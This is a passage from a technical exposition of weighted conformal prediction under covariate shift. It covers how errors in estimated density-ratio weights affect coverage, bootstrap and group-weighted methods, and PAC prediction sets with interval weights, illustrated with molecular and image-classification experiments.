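Laghuvarapu and colleagues compared several weight estimators inside conformal prediction on five datasets of molecules, with labels such as toxicity or activity against HIV. For each dataset, they used the 15% of molecules whose structural fingerprints were farthest from the average as the target. They computed the weights on a 64-dimensional layer of the prediction model and capped the weights from kernel mean matching at 30. They averaged the results over five runs.

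A selective version of kernel mean matching excludes target inputs that the calibration data cannot represent. Each target input gets a selection variable between 0 and 1, and the variables must average at least 0.5. The solver chooses these variables and the calibration weights together to make the match as close as possible. The procedure then drops target inputs with values below 0.2 and reruns ordinary kernel mean matching on the rest. Selection uses only the inputs, so it does not change the relation between input and label.

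The table gives coverage at a target of 90%. The figures for the selective version apply only to the retained molecules.

| Dataset | No weights | Classifier odds | Kernel mean matching | Selective version | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 69.8% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 71% |
| Tox21 | 58.6% | 93.1% | 84.7% | 89.2% | 58% |
| BBB-Martins | 43.9% | 46.7% | 71.9% | 68.5% | 60% |
| hERG | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 77% |
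| HIV | 68.4% | 99.7% | 78.7% | 88.0% | 62% |

Weights based on classifier odds worked well on some datasets and failed on others. On the HIV dataset, they gave 99.7% coverage at every target from 50% to 95%, as would happen if a few high-scoring calibration molecules held nearly all the weight. The researchers also tried estimating the two densities separately and dividing them. With this method, first reducing the 64 dimensions to 8 brought coverage closer to the 90% target on all five datasets. On Tox21, coverage rose from 56% to 85%.

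Across coverage targets from 50% to 90%, the selective version had the smallest average gap between actual and intended coverage on every dataset. Its gap was 55% smaller than the 8-dimensional density method's, but without selection the reduction was only about 19%. Much of the gain came with the decision to leave out difficult molecules. The other estimators weren't tested on the retained molecules alone, so we can't tell how much better the selective weights are. The selective version also gives no prediction set for 23% to 42% of the molecules.

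If the score distribution varies smoothly with the input, the theory bounds the coverage gap for the retained molecules by the sum of two terms. The first is the remaining mismatch between the weighted calibration inputs and the target, and the second shrinks as the effective sample size grows. At 95% confidence, the second term is about 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. Even with equal weights, it would exceed 13 percentage points on every dataset except HIV. A good estimator must therefore balance reducing the mismatch against keeping the effective sample size large, but the bound is too loose to guarantee much at these sample sizes.

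BBB-Martins remained far below the target under every method. It has only 305 calibration molecules, and how the researchers created the shift may also matter. They split each dataset by distance from the average fingerprint, so the source and target molecules hardly overlap in fingerprint space and a density ratio on the fingerprints does not exist. Weighting can work only if the two groups overlap in the learned layer's output and their labels depend on that output in the same way.

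### Which inputs to use, and how many

Most proofs for estimated weights treat ŵ as a fixed function, which requires estimating it from source inputs outside the calibration set. In practice, analysts often reuse the calibration inputs, and this can work better than using the true weights. Suppose night-time images make up 10% of the source distribution and 50% of the target distribution, but happen to make up 12% of the calibration set. The true weights, 5 for night-time images and 5/9 for the rest, would give night-time images 55% of the total calibration weight. An analyst who estimates the source shares from the calibration set would use weights of 0.5/0.12 ≈ 4.2 and 0.5/0.88 ≈ 0.57 instead, which give night-time images exactly 50%.

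In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi works out this effect for a normally distributed input whose mean shifts, with the shift estimated as the difference between two sample means. For large samples, m times the variance of the miss rate across calibration samples is approximately

- σ² with the true weights,
- σ² + γ²(m/N_Q + m/N_P) with a separate source sample,
- σ² + γ²(m/N_Q − 1) with the calibration inputs as the source sample,

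where γ measures how strongly the chance of a low score varies with the input. A separate sample always adds variance. Reusing the calibration inputs matches the true weights when there are as many target inputs as calibration examples, and beats them when there are more. An analyst who resamples the data to measure this variance must re-estimate the weights each time, because holding them fixed gives the wrong answer.

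These results assume a correct model of the ratio with a fixed number of parameters. Pournaderi leaves open the problem of proving a finite-sample PAC guarantee that exploits the effect. Reuse is riskier with a flexible classifier, which can memorise the calibration inputs as source examples and give them weights that are too small compared with those of new inputs.

More flexible estimators also need more data. For least-squares fitting with a cap, Wang and Goel prove a bound in which the required number of source inputs grows with the fourth power of the cap, and the required number of target inputs grows with its square. Under this bound, halving the guaranteed average error of the weights requires 16 times as many inputs of both kinds. The constants are unspecified, so an analyst cannot use the bound to determine whether 200 target inputs are enough.

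## How much coverage is lost when the weights are wrong?

Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage on the population whose density ratio the analyst supplies. If the analyst uses an estimate ŵ in place of the true ratio w, the guarantee applies to an implied population Q̂ instead of the target Q. Q̂ has input density ŵ(x)p(x), where p is the input density of the source P and ŵ is rescaled to average one under P.

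In the example with daytime and night-time images, the source is 90% daytime and the target is half and half, so the true weights are 5/9 for daytime images and 5 for night-time images. Suppose an underconfident classifier gives weights of 7/9 and 3 instead. These weights describe a population with 0.9 × 7/9 = 70% daytime images and 0.1 × 3 = 30% night-time images. The procedure then has its nominal coverage on this 70/30 mix rather than on the 50/50 mix where the model runs.

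### A bound from the average weight error

*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* turns this observation into a bound. If ŵ averages one under P and the analyst estimated it without using the calibration set, then

coverage on Q ≥ 1 − α − ½ E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

The proof by Lei and Candès has three steps:

1. Imagine a test example whose input comes from Q̂ and whose label follows the usual distribution given the input. For this example ŵ is the exact density ratio, so the theorem for known weights applies and coverage on Q̂ is at least 1 − α.
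2. Fix the calibration set. By the same argument as for unweighted sets, coverage on Q and coverage on Q̂ then differ by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions.
3. The distance between two densities is half the integral of their absolute difference. Here that is half the integral of |ŵ(x)p(x) − w(x)p(x)|, which equals ½ E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

The bound applies to coverage averaged over calibration sets, and it holds for every model and every distribution of labels. When no scores tie and the weights are not too heavy-tailed, coverage is also at most 1 − α plus the same weight error and a term that vanishes as the calibration set grows.

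The rescaling matters because a constant factor in ŵ would change the mean absolute error but not the prediction sets.

Across the two groups, the mean absolute error in the weights is 0.9 × 2/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. Half of this is 0.2, which is also the amount by which the weights understate the share of night-time images. At a nominal 90%, the bound therefore guarantees only 70% coverage.

### Which errors matter

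The actual loss is usually much smaller. Suppose the weights of 7/9 and 3 lead to a threshold that misses 4% of the daytime images and 24% of the night-time ones. On the implied mix, the miss rate is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 24% = 10%, so coverage appears to be 90% on the weighted calibration data. On the real target, the miss rate is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 24% = 14%, so coverage is 86%. The loss of four percentage points is the error in the night-time share times the difference between the groups' miss rates, 0.2 × (24% − 4%).

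A loss of 20 points would require sets that always fail at night and never by day. Such sets would miss 30% of the implied mix, which is more than the permitted 10%. The worst case at the permitted rate is a threshold that misses a third of the night-time images and no daytime ones, which gives 83.3% coverage on the target. In general, the target miss rate is at most α times the largest value of w(x)/ŵ(x), here 5/3. This limit can be tighter than the one from the average error when α is small, but it is useless if ŵ is close to zero where the target has inputs.

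Errors can also raise coverage. If the estimated weights had implied a mix of 30% daytime and 70% night-time images, a threshold that misses one in seven night-time images and no daytime images would miss 10% of that mix. It would miss about 7% of the target images, so the sets would be larger than necessary. Coverage falls only when the estimate gives too little weight to inputs on which the model does badly.

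Pournaderi makes this precise in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. Let F_Q(t) be the share of target examples with scores of at most t, and let F_Q̂(t) be the same share in the implied population. The discrepancy

Δ = the largest value of |F_Q(t) − F_Q̂(t)| over all thresholds t

limits how much the miss rate at any threshold can differ between the two populations. With ŵ rescaled to average one, it satisfies

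Δ ≤ ½ E_P| E_P[w(X) − ŵ(X) | S] | ≤ ½ E_P|w(X) − ŵ(X)|,

where S is the score of the true label. The inner average in the middle expression runs over all source examples with the same score. Positive and negative weight errors cancel there if they occur equally often at each score, so only errors related to the score remain.

For example, suppose two cameras each supply half of the images in both populations, and the model's scores have the same distribution for both cameras. All the true weights are 1. An estimator that overfits might give one camera a weight of 1.5 and the other 0.5. Half the mean absolute error is then 0.25, so the general bound allows coverage to fall from 90% to 65%. But Δ is zero, so no coverage is lost. The unequal weights do make the threshold more variable, as if the calibration set were 20% smaller.

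In the day-and-night example, Δ is 0.2 times the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. The gap at the threshold is 20 points. If that is the largest gap, Δ is four points, which equals the actual loss. If the largest gap is instead 50 points, at some lower score, Δ is ten points and overstates the loss.

### The same shift for every analyst

The bound of Lei and Candès concerns average coverage. Pournaderi's theorem also describes how miss rates vary between analysts who share a model and an estimate ŵ but have different calibration samples. For the version of the procedure with a single threshold,

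P(miss rate on Q > α + Δ + γ) ≤ exp(−2mγ²/B̂²),

where B̂ is the largest rescaled estimated weight and γ is any positive margin. Upper limits on the miss rate carry over to the full procedure, because counting the test input's weight can only raise the threshold.

The proof again compares Q with Q̂. The weights are exact for Q̂, so under Q̂ the miss rate varies only because the calibration sample is random. Replacing Q̂ by Q changes the miss rate by at most Δ. A second form of the theorem replaces the exponent by −mγ²/(2B̂α(1 − α) + (8/3)B̂γ), which is often much better. With B̂ = 3, α = 0.1 and 10,000 calibration examples, it shows that at least 95% of analysts have a miss rate of at most 10% + Δ + 1.4 percentage points. With 100,000 examples, the last term falls to 0.4 points, but Δ stays the same.

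When the weights are wrong, more calibration data can increase the share of analysts whose miss rate exceeds their target. In the day-and-night example, miss rates concentrate around 14% as the calibration set grows, so eventually nearly every analyst exceeds the 10% target. With the true weights and no inflation of the target level, about half would.

### An experiment with two estimators

Pournaderi measured both the weight error and the discrepancy in a simulation where the true weights were known. The five input variables were uniform between −1 and 1 in the source distribution. The target density was proportional to exp(2x₁), so large values of the first variable, x₁, were more common in the target. The largest true weight was 4.07. The label noise increased with x₁, so the target had more inputs in the region where a least-squares model made larger errors.

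The two estimators were logistic regression, which fits this type of shift exactly, and a ratio of kernel density estimates, which smooths each sample and divides the results. Both used unlabelled inputs separate from the 2,000 calibration examples. The permitted miss rate α was 10%. The last column shows the inflation needed to keep the miss rate within α + Δ for 95% of calibration samples.

| Estimator | Inputs from each population | Half the mean weight error | Discrepancy Δ | Largest estimated weight | Required inflation |
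|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 250 | 5.8 points | 0.3 points | 6.2 | 5.5 points |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 5.8 points | 0.2 points | 6.5 | 5.7 points |
| Logistic regression | 4,000 | 2.0 points | 0.5 points | 4.5 | 4.5 points |
| Kernel estimate | 1,000 | 18.9 points | 0.3 points | 36.5 | 19.6 points |

The discrepancies are small enough that simulation error accounts for much of their variation, so the apparent increase at 4,000 inputs means little. For logistic regression, they were 4 to 28 times smaller than half the mean weight error. For the kernel estimate, the general bound guarantees only about 71% coverage, but the discrepancy was a third of a percentage point. It was this small because most of the weight error lay in directions that barely affected the scores.

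Without inflation, the sets from each estimator missed more than 10% of the time for about half of the 500 simulated calibration samples, much as they would with true weights. The kernel estimate failed only for Pournaderi's PAC guarantee, which required inflating the 90% target by 19.6 points because the estimate's largest weight was 36.5, nine times the true maximum. The resulting level is above 100%, so only the set that contains every label has the guarantee. The estimate's maximum could be higher still, since 36.5 was the largest value among only 50,000 random inputs.

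With logistic regression, inflation was feasible and none of the 500 samples had a miss rate above 10%, but the sets were conservative, with median coverage of 94% to 96%. An estimator therefore has to avoid extreme weights as well as errors related to the score. The small discrepancies are weaker evidence about real data, where the ratio model can be wrong in the directions that affect the predictive model's errors.

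### Why the analyst cannot compute the discrepancy

Calculating Δ requires the score distributions in both populations. The analyst can estimate F_Q̂ by weighting the calibration scores with ŵ. Estimating F_Q requires either target labels or the true weights, and the analyst has neither.

The same calibration set and the same ŵ can occur with different coverage losses. If the real target is the 70/30 mix, Δ is zero, but if it is the 50/50 mix, coverage is 86%. Any statistic computed from only the calibration set and ŵ has the same value in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. A correction based on such a statistic would have to be large enough for the 50/50 mix, even though the 70/30 mix needs none.

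The unlabelled target inputs can reveal some errors in the weights. In this example, counting the night-time images would show that 30% is wrong. But once the analyst has used those inputs to fit ŵ, only the error that the fit failed to detect remains. A new sample of target inputs can reveal further differences, for example in the average of some variable. To convert such a difference into a loss of coverage, the analyst must also know how the scores depend on that variable.

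With a labelled sample from the target, an analyst could compare its scores directly with the weighted calibration scores. In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi derives a test based on the largest gap between the two score distributions. Detecting a moderate loss of coverage takes many labels. With 100 labelled target examples, the 95% margin of error for their score distribution is about 14 percentage points, and reducing it to four points takes more than 1,100 examples. An analyst with that many labels could calibrate on the target directly. Finding a gap also wouldn't show whether the weights are wrong or the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

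Without such labels, protecting coverage requires something else, such as a range that contains each true weight or a model of the labels accurate enough that wrong weights reduce coverage only slightly.

### Weights fitted on the calibration inputs

The results so far treat ŵ as a fixed function, estimated without the calibration set. Reusing the calibration inputs to fit ŵ can make coverage less variable than it would be with the true weights, because the estimate partly corrects for chance imbalances in the calibration set.

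*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* gives a large-sample theory for this case. If the ratio model is not too flexible and ŵ converges to w, the weighted share of calibration scores below a threshold t has two sources of error. The first is the sampling error that the true weights would also have. The second is the difference F_Q̂(t) − F_Q(t), even though ŵ now depends on the calibration inputs. For a model with a parameter θ, this difference is approximately

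(θ̂ − θ) × E_P[w′(X)(F(t|X) − F_Q(t))],

where w′ is the derivative of the weight with respect to θ and F(t|x) is the probability of a score of at most t at input x. If θ is the target share of night-time images, the expectation is the difference between the groups' coverage, 76% − 96%. Multiplying by the error of −0.2 gives the four points by which the weighted calibration data overstate coverage in the example.

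When the calibration inputs are also used to estimate θ̂, the two errors can be negatively correlated and partly cancel. Pournaderi tested this in simulations with 2,000 calibration examples, an 80% coverage target, and a normally distributed input whose mean shifted by one standard deviation. Estimating θ̂ from the calibration inputs and 8,000 target inputs lowered the variance of the miss rate by just under 3% compared with using the true weights. The standard deviation fell from about 1.92 to 1.89 percentage points, which is a statistically clear but practically negligible effect.

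The usual weighted threshold can be improved even when the true weights are known, so it wastes information. The true weights average exactly one under the source distribution, but their average in any calibration sample is a little above or below one. This deviation indicates how unrepresentative the sample is, and a corrected threshold can use it. In the same simulation, the correction should in theory lower the variance by 20%, and the measured reduction was close to that. However, the corrected procedure no longer has the exact finite-sample guarantee of average coverage.

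### Measuring the variation with a bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates the variability of a procedure by repeating it on samples drawn with replacement from the data. With estimated weights, each repetition has to include the estimation:

1. Draw m calibration examples with replacement, keeping each input together with its score.
2. Draw new samples in the same way from the unlabelled target inputs and from any separate source inputs.
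3. Fit the density ratio again on these samples and compute new weights.
4. Record how far the weighted share of scores below the original threshold has moved.

The 90th percentile of these movements gives the inflation that should leave only 10% of analysts with too high a miss rate. An analyst who skips the third step and keeps the original weights measures the variation that would occur with the true weights. This measurement is too low when estimation adds variance and too high when reuse reduces it.

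Pournaderi compared the two bootstraps in a simulation with weights of at most 4/3. The model was noisy where most source inputs lay and accurate where most target inputs lay. The table gives the predicted variance of the miss rate, multiplied by the number of calibration examples (2,000), and the share of samples in which the inflated sets still missed too often, which was intended to be 10%.

| Source inputs used for the ratio | Target inputs | Variance × 2,000 | Failures, weights kept | Failures, weights refitted |
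|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true weights) | None | 0.147 | 8.9% | n/a |
| Separate sample of 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.193 | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Calibration inputs | 500 | 0.248 | 16.8% | 10.2% |
| Calibration inputs | 2,000 | 0.160 | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| Calibration inputs | 8,000 | 0.138 | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Calibration inputs | 32,000 | 0.133 | 8.6% | 10.1% |

Estimating the weights increased the variance by 69% with 500 target inputs and reduced it by 10% with 32,000. The number of target inputs needed for reuse to give a lower variance than the true weights depends on the shift. It must exceed the number of calibration examples for the normal shift, and 1.78 times that number here.

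Refitting worked less well for the normal shift, whose weights are unbounded. With 125 target inputs, failures fell from 16.9% to 12.9%, still above the intended 10%. A few very large weights dominate the variance estimate in such samples. When those weights happen to belong to examples with low scores, the threshold is too low and the bootstrap also underestimates the variance, so the inflation is too small when it is most needed.

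These results also require the ratio model to be correct. If the model cannot represent the true weights, every bootstrap refit reweights the data toward roughly the same wrong population. The bootstrap then measures the variation around a 14% miss rate, but not the gap between 14% and the intended 10%.

### When only the group shares change

*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) studies shifts that change only the shares of known groups. Its example is a survey of students in a city's schools. Schools that have more money or are more willing to take part contribute too many students, but the survey selects students at random within each school. The weight then depends only on the school, so the analyst has to estimate each school's share instead of an arbitrary function of the input.

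Let q_k be the target share of group k and n_k the number of calibration examples from it. The method gives each of these examples the weight q_k/n_k, so that each group's total weight equals its target share, and uses the weighted (1 − α) quantile of the scores as the threshold. This threshold is the same for every test input, so the analyst doesn't need to know the input's group. If a group has no calibration examples, the method assigns its whole share to a score of infinity. If that share is above α, every prediction set contains all labels.

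Dividing by n_k uses the calibration set to estimate each group's share of the source, and errors in this estimate do little harm. At any fixed threshold, the fraction of a group's calibration scores below it is correct on average, whether the group has 80 images or 120. Weighting these fractions by the correct target shares gives an estimate of the fraction for the target that is also correct on average. The remaining error comes from sampling the scores, and it shrinks as the groups' errors average out.

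Lei and Candès's bound does not account for this averaging. If a separate source sample contains about 25 examples from each group, the estimated shares are typically off by about 16%, and the bound allows coverage to fall by about eight percentage points, whether there are ten groups or a thousand. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove far tighter limits, which remain useful when the groups are small, as long as there are many groups. Using a separate threshold for each group would give a stronger guarantee, that coverage holds within every group, but it would require a fairly large calibration sample from each one.

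The guarantee is still slightly below 1 − α, and adding the test input's weight does not remove the shortfall. Most of the analysis also assumes that the target shares are known, either from abundant unlabelled data or because the analyst chooses them. For example, setting every q_k to 1/K gives coverage averaged equally over K schools. Errors in the target shares do not cancel in the same way. If the analyst enters 70/30 and the truth is 50/50, coverage in the earlier example is again 86%. With 200 unlabelled target images, the night-time share has a margin of error of about seven points. An error of that size lowers coverage by at most about 1.4 points if the groups' miss rates differ by 20 points.

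### Weights fixed in advance

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, the 2022 paper by Barber and colleagues, covers weights that do not estimate a density ratio at all. The analyst chooses a number u_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration example before seeing the data, and the test example has weight 1. Let d_i be the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration example i and that of the test example. For independent data, the loss of coverage is at most

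2 × (u_1d_1 + … + u_md_m) / (1 + u_1 + … + u_m).

This bound is useful when the data drift gradually, so that recent examples resemble the test data more closely than old ones do. Suppose 100 calibration examples are recent, with a distance of 0.02, and 100 are old, with a distance of 0.1. If every example has a weight of 1, the coverage loss is at most 11.9 percentage points. Reducing the weight of the old examples to 0.1 lowers this limit to 5.4 points, but also reduces the effective sample size from 200 to about 120. The analyst can run the procedure without knowing the distances, but needs upper limits on them to know how much coverage it guarantees.

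Fixed weights cannot correct a shift from one source population to one target, because every calibration example is then equally far from the target. In the day-and-night example, the bound stays close to 0.8 unless the total calibration weight is small, and a total small enough to make the bound useful makes every prediction set contain all labels. Correcting this kind of shift requires weights that depend on the input.

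## How do PAC prediction sets allow for uncertainty in the weights?

An analyst with a single estimate of the weights cannot tell how much errors in that estimate reduce coverage. Park and colleagues therefore give each weight an interval and choose a threshold that is safe for every combination of weights inside the intervals. If the intervals contain the true weights, the prediction sets have a PAC guarantee on the target distribution. The method extends a procedure for known weights, which extends one for data without a shift.

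### Counting misses without a shift

For a fixed threshold, the number of misses among m independent calibration examples has a binomial distribution, where the probability of each miss is the threshold's true miss rate. Clopper and Pearson showed in 1934 how to turn this count into an upper confidence limit on that rate. For k misses, the limit is the lowest rate θ at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of at most δ. The true miss rate exceeds this limit for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets.

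The PAC procedure uses the lowest threshold whose limit is at most α. The analyst finds the largest k for which a binomial variable with m trials and probability α has at most a δ chance of being k or less, then sets the threshold so that k calibration scores lie above it. With m = 10,000, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, k is 950, so the threshold is the 9,050th smallest score. With m = 999, the threshold is the same as under the exact Beta correction.

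The Clopper–Pearson limit holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but the analyst picks the threshold after seeing the scores. The guarantee still holds because raising a threshold can only remove misses. Assume continuous scores and let t* be the threshold whose true miss rate is exactly α. If the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above α, it must be below t*. The calibration set then has at most k misses at t*, since it has only k at the chosen threshold. The number of misses at t* is binomial with probability α, so it is k or fewer with probability at most δ.

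### Known weights: discard examples until the rest look like the target

Now suppose that there is a shift and that the analyst knows the weights and their largest value B. Park and colleagues use rejection sampling, a technique that John von Neumann described in 1951, to turn the source sample into a smaller target sample:

1. For each calibration example, draw a random number V_i, uniform between 0 and 1.
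2. Keep the example if V_i ≤ w(X_i)/B, and discard it otherwise.
3. Apply the procedure for unshifted data to the N examples that remain.

A source input x has density p(x) and is kept with probability w(x)/B, so the kept inputs have density proportional to p(x)w(x)/B = q(x)/B. Since B is constant, they follow the target input distribution. Under covariate shift, the distribution of labels given inputs is the same in source and target, so the kept labeled examples follow Q. Given N, they are independent draws from Q, and the binomial argument applies. It holds for each value of N and therefore overall.

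In the example with daytime and night-time images, the weights are 5/9 and 5, so B = 5. With 10,000 calibration images, the procedure keeps all of the roughly 1,000 night-time images and each of the 9,000 daytime images with probability 1/9. About 2,000 images remain, half from each group. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the procedure permits 177 misses among 2,000 images, so the threshold is the 1,823rd smallest remaining score. The permitted share of misses is 8.85%, compared with 9.5% for 10,000 images and no shift.

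The number of examples that remain, N, averages m/B. In this case N has a standard deviation of 40, and the permitted number of misses usually lies between about 170 and 185. If N is below 29, the upper limit on the miss rate is above 10% even when the sample has no misses, and the analyst must output every label. So with B = 5, the practical minimum is about 145 calibration examples.

Park and colleagues also describe a cruder method that discards no data. No weight exceeds B, so the target miss rate is at most B times the source miss rate, and the analyst can run the unshifted procedure with a permitted miss rate of α/B. In the example, α/B is 2%, which allows 176 misses among all 10,000 source images. This baseline is efficient only if nearly all misses fall on inputs with the largest weight. A threshold that misses 4% of the daytime images and 13.7% of the night-time ones has an acceptable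 target miss rate of 8.85%, but its source miss rate of 5% is almost three times what the baseline allows.

### A limit on a classifier's error rate

The same bound applies to a classifier that outputs one label per input, because that label is a prediction set with one member, which misses when the label is wrong. The Clopper–Pearson limit for the errors among the remaining examples is therefore an upper limit on the classifier's error rate on the target.

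Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of daytime images and 30% of night-time images. It misclassifies about 1,200 of 10,000 source images, so the ordinary 95% upper limit on its error rate is 12.5%. That limit is correct for the source, but the target error rate is 20%. After rejection sampling, the classifier is wrong on about 400 of the 2,000 remaining images, and the limit is 21.5%.

This calculation doesn't require a search over thresholds, but the analyst must fix the classifier before looking at the calibration labels. An analyst who wants to compare ten classifiers and keep the best can compute each limit with δ/10 in place of δ. All ten limits then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

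### Uncertain weights: take the worst end of every interval

Suppose next that the analyst knows only an interval for each weight, with a lower end l_i and an upper end u_i. B is now the largest upper end. The method draws the random numbers V_i once and tests the candidate thresholds from a fixed list. At each threshold it uses

- the upper end u_i for every calibration example that the threshold misses, and
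- the lower end l_i for every example that it covers.

The method keeps each example whose V_i is at most its chosen weight divided by B, and computes the Clopper–Pearson limit from the examples it keeps. The final threshold is the lowest candidate for which the limit is at most α both there and at every higher candidate.

No other choice of weights inside the intervals gives a higher limit. To see why, consider how the limit changes when one example joins the sample:

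- Another miss cannot lower the limit. One more trial adds at most one miss, so for any rate θ, at most k + 1 misses in n + 1 trials is at least as likely as at most k misses in n trials. The probability therefore falls to δ at the same θ or a higher one.
- Another covered example cannot raise the limit. One more trial never removes a miss, so at most k misses in n + 1 trials is no more likely than at most k in n trials.

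Because the random numbers are fixed, a larger weight can only add an example to the sample, and a smaller weight can only remove it. Raising the weight of a missed example or lowering the weight of a covered one therefore raises the limit or leaves it unchanged. The rule gives the highest limit because it moves the weight of every missed example to the upper end of its range and the weight of every covered example to the lower end.

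If the intervals contain all the true weights, this limit is at least as high as the limit under the true weights. The chosen threshold is then at least as high as the threshold for known weights, and its miss rate is no higher. The method can fail if some interval does not contain its weight, which has probability at most δ_w, or if the calibration sample is unrepresentative, which has probability at most δ_C. The total probability of failure is therefore at most δ_w + δ_C, which equals δ because Park and colleagues set both terms to δ/2. This bound holds even if the two failures are dependent, so the analyst can compute the intervals from the same calibration inputs.

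The worst-case rule has a drawback even when the weights are known fairly well. Suppose the night-time weight lies between 4.5 and 5.6 and the daytime weight between 0.54 and 0.58, roughly the ranges we would get from counting 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each population. Suppose also that the target miss rate is 8.5%, and that a threshold misses 3% of the daytime images and 14% of the night-time ones.

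| Calibration images | Number | Weight used | Chance of staying | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, daytime | 270 | 0.58 | 10.4% | 28 |
| Missed, night-time | 140 | 5.6 | 100% | 140 |
| Covered, daytime | 8,730 | 0.54 | 9.6% | 842 |
| Covered, night-time | 860 | 4.5 | 80.4% | 691 |

With the true weights, about 170 of 2,000 remaining images would be misses, and the threshold would pass. Under the worst-case rule, 168 of about 1,701 are misses, but only 145 are allowed with δ_C = 0.025. The threshold therefore fails, and the analyst has to raise it until the target miss rate is about 7.3%.

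Part of this caution is unnecessary. The rule gives missed and covered night-time images different weights, although all night-time images have the same true weight. It also doesn't require the weights to average one over the source, as the true weights do. Park and colleagues considered limiting the sum of the weights as well, but this makes the worst case hard to compute exactly.

The construction also works for label shift, in which class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Each weight then applies to a class instead of an input. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) derives tighter confidence regions for these weights, which lead to smaller prediction sets.

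### Intervals from ten bins

Park and colleagues compute the intervals from the same ten bins they use to calibrate the odds of their source-versus-target classifier, which they choose so that each bin holds about the same number of source inputs. The counts of source and target inputs in a bin are both binomial, so Clopper–Pearson limits apply to the bin's share of each population. The lower end of the weight's interval is the lower limit for the target share divided by the upper limit for the source share, and the upper end is the upper limit for the target share divided by the lower limit for the source share.

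Take a bin that holds 1,000 of 10,000 source inputs and 3,000 of 10,000 target inputs, so that the estimated weight is 3. Ten bins, two populations and two limits for each share make 40 limits in all. With δ_w = 0.025, each may fail with probability 0.025/40. The source share then lies between 9.1% and 11.0% and the target share between 28.5% and 31.5%. The weight lies between 28.5/11.0 ≈ 2.6 and 31.5/9.1 ≈ 3.5. (Park and colleagues divide δ_w by 20, one part for each share, although each share has two limits that can fail. By a strict count, their intervals could fail with a probability of up to 2δ_w.)

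These are limits on the bin's average weight, and the proof needs the weight of every input in the bin. A smoothness constant E is meant to close this gap. Let v be the volume of the bin. If the source density were constant inside it, v·p(x) would equal the bin's source share for every input x. The method assumes a condition under which v·p(x) differs from that share by at most E, and v·q(x) differs from the target share by at most E. Since w(x) is the ratio of v·q(x) to v·p(x), its interval becomes

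(lower target limit − E)/(upper source limit + E) ≤ w(x) ≤ (upper target limit + E)/(lower source limit − E).

| E | Interval for the weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| 0.001 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 to 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 to 9.0 |

At E = 0.1 there is no upper limit, because E exceeds the lower limit for the source share. In their experiments, Park and colleagues set E to 0.001, which hardly widens the interval.

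They also take B from the upper ends of these intervals. The proof for known weights assumes B is fixed in advance, so applying it strictly would mean computing B from inputs outside the calibration set.

### The first demonstration on images

Park and colleagues tested the method on two image collections, DomainNet and ImageNet. DomainNet has 345 classes of objects in six styles, such as sketches, paintings and infographics. The source mixed all six styles and the target was one of them, so the target inputs also occurred in the source. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the source was the original photographs. One target, ImageNet-C13, had the same kind of photographs with 13 types of synthetic distortion at five levels of severity. The other, ImageNet-PGD, had photographs with small adversarial changes, computed to make a classifier fail.

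Each model was a ResNet101 neural network, trained on labelled source images and unlabelled target images to produce similar internal features for both. The calibration sets had 50,000 images for DomainNet and 20,000 for ImageNet, and both used α = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. The table gives the average miss rate on labelled target images over 100 trials, followed by the average number of labels per prediction set.

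| Target | Unweighted PAC sets | Weighted conformal | α/B baseline | Interval weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six styles (no shift) | 9.4%, 10.5 | 9.9%, 9.5 | 9.3%, 10.7 | 7.0%, 17.0 |
| Sketch | 14.2%, 13.1 | 11.6%, 18.6 | 2.0%, 141.7 | 7.8%, 40.3 |
| Painting | 15.9%, 15.4 | 11.3%, 30.0 | 2.5%, 125.4 | 7.6%, 52.8 |
| Quickdraw | 6.9%, 5.9 | 9.7%, 3.8 | 2.1%, 23.8 | 6.7%, 6.1 |
| Real | 7.9%, 8.7 | 8.7%, 7.2 | 3.2%, 47.8 | 6.8%, 11.8 |
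| Clipart | 10.5%, 10.2 | 10.1%, 10.9 | 0.0%, 345 | 6.0%, 25.7 |
| Infograph | 36.3%, 36.4 | 11.4%, 165.1 | 0.0%, 345 | 7.8%, 216.4 |
| ImageNet-PGD | 9.0%, 5.5 | 9.6%, 4.7 | 0.0%, 1,000 | 4.9%, 13.9 |
| ImageNet-C13 | 12.7%, 9.3 | 11.1%, 67.0 | 0.0%, 1,000 | 6.1%, 35.8 |

Interval weights kept the average miss rate below 10% in all nine rows, while unweighted sets and weighted conformal prediction each exceeded 10% in five. The α/B baseline also stayed below 10% in every row, but in four rows its sets contained every label. For one picture of a sea turtle, the unweighted set contained only "brain", while the set from interval weights also included "sea turtle".

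A valid prediction set can give the user little information, as the results on Infograph show. The classifier's top prediction was wrong on 71% of the infographics, compared with 37% of the sketches. The method kept the miss rate at 7.8% by including an average of 216 of the 345 labels in each set.

The row without a shift shows the effect of the intervals alone. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.00001, the Clopper–Pearson rule permits a miss rate of about 9.4%, which is what the unweighted sets had. Interval weights lowered the miss rate to 7.0% and increased the average set size from 10.5 labels to 17. The very small δ therefore had little effect, and most of the caution came from uncertainty about the weights, which were in fact all equal to 1.

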